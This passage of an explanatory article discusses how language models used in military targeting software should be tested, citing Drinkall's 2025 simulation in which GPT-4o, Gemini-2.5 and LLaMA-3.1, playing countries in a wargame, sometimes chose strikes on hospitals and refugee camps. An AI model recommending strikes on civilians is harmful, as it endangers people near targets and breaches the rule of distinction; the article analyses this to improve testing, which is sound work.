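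A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple. Users need longer to rebuild their workflows and learn the new model's weaknesses, and those with the most customised workflows had the most to relearn. Kahn worried about "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias" early on, because people would look for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones.

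Michael described the results favourably. He said users of MSS liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. Vincent quotes no error rates from him. Users may prefer a model because it is more accurate, but also because it writes more confidently or refuses less often. They can notice speed more easily than a fact the model left out of a summary.

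Michael has good reason to want several models, since the leading supplier might fall behind, and a force with tested alternatives could switch quickly if one failed. But more models require more testing. If three suppliers each released four new models a year, testers would have an average of one new model a month, and running 3,000 trials on each would take 36,000 trials a year. Running the same cases through all three suppliers' models would help reveal errors, although models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

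### Language models choose targets in a simulation

Drinkall's 2025 experiment shows how targeting behaviour might be tested. He ran 90 simulated crises using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six invented countries in an air conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and each country could choose up to three of 30 possible actions per turn. These included diplomacy, strikes on military targets, strikes on "dual-use" targets such as power plants and railway stations, and strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

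Drinkall counts any strike on a civilian target as a breach of the rule of distinction. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, depending on the circumstances.

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two thirds | About one third | About one sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

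Only LLaMA and Gemini showed a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes, and that number did not vary clearly by region. Drinkall also estimated the deaths expected from a strike on each civilian or dual-use target, based on three historical attacks of that kind. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have missed much of the harm.

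The civilian strikes also came in clusters. Gemini's 27 strikes all occurred in five of its 30 simulations, an average of more than five in each. LLaMA's strikes, about 104 in 20 simulations, also averaged around five in each. Once such strikes began, they usually continued, perhaps because the countries were retaliating against one another. A tester who treated the 252 possible actions in one simulation as independent trials would therefore greatly overestimate how much the test had shown.

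The experiment is a poor guide to how often MSS might recommend an unlawful strike. The models played whole governments rather than advising an officer, the menu offered refugee camps as targets, and much more capable models have since replaced all three. Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions would behave. But he is right that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. User preference and speed, the qualities Michael praised in public, do not measure that risk.

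A test of the language model in MSS would have to resemble the work it does there. Testers could take 1,000 files on possible targets and add one fact to each, for example that a family moved into the farmhouse in spring. They would then have the model summarize each file and count the summaries that omit the added fact. They could repeat the test with the fact written in another language, placed in a long annex, or contradicted by an older report. The test would be easy to rerun for each new model, and it would measure an error that the approving officer has almost no chance of noticing.

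### Testing before use or during it

Fast testing in the field has advantages. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, which a test in one season would have missed. Field users also encounter the enemy's latest decoys, whereas a long laboratory test may not finish until the model is out of date.

Field users mainly report the errors they can see. Independent testers who placed the test vehicles themselves can also count missed launchers and false labels that nobody noticed. If they keep the test cases secret, developers can't train the model to pass them. In a war, much of the harm from errors discovered in use falls on people near the target.

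Delaying a new model for testing can also lead to more errors. Suppose the current model gets 2% of its recommendations wrong, and US forces consider 340 targets a day, roughly the number they struck daily in Iran. The developer of a new model promises an error rate of 1%. If that is true, holding the model back for a 30-day test means about 102 additional wrong recommendations. But if its true error rate is 4%, using it untested for those 30 days means 204 additional ones. With these numbers, immediate use makes sense only if the developer's promise has more than a two-in-three chance of being right. In peacetime, when the forces strike few targets or none, there is much less reason to skip the test.

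The military can avoid some of this trade-off by running the new model alongside the old one without showing officers the new model's output. At 340 targets a day, this would produce 3,000 comparisons in about nine days, under real conditions and without affecting any strikes. Testers would still have to find out which model was right whenever the two disagreed, and check a sample of the cases where they agreed.

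This method tests the model and some of the software but not the user, because officers never see the new recommendations. Testing the user would require crews to work with the new version in an exercise. The 90-day cycle already includes an exercise, which would be a much better test if someone other than the developers placed the decoys and kept the answer key.
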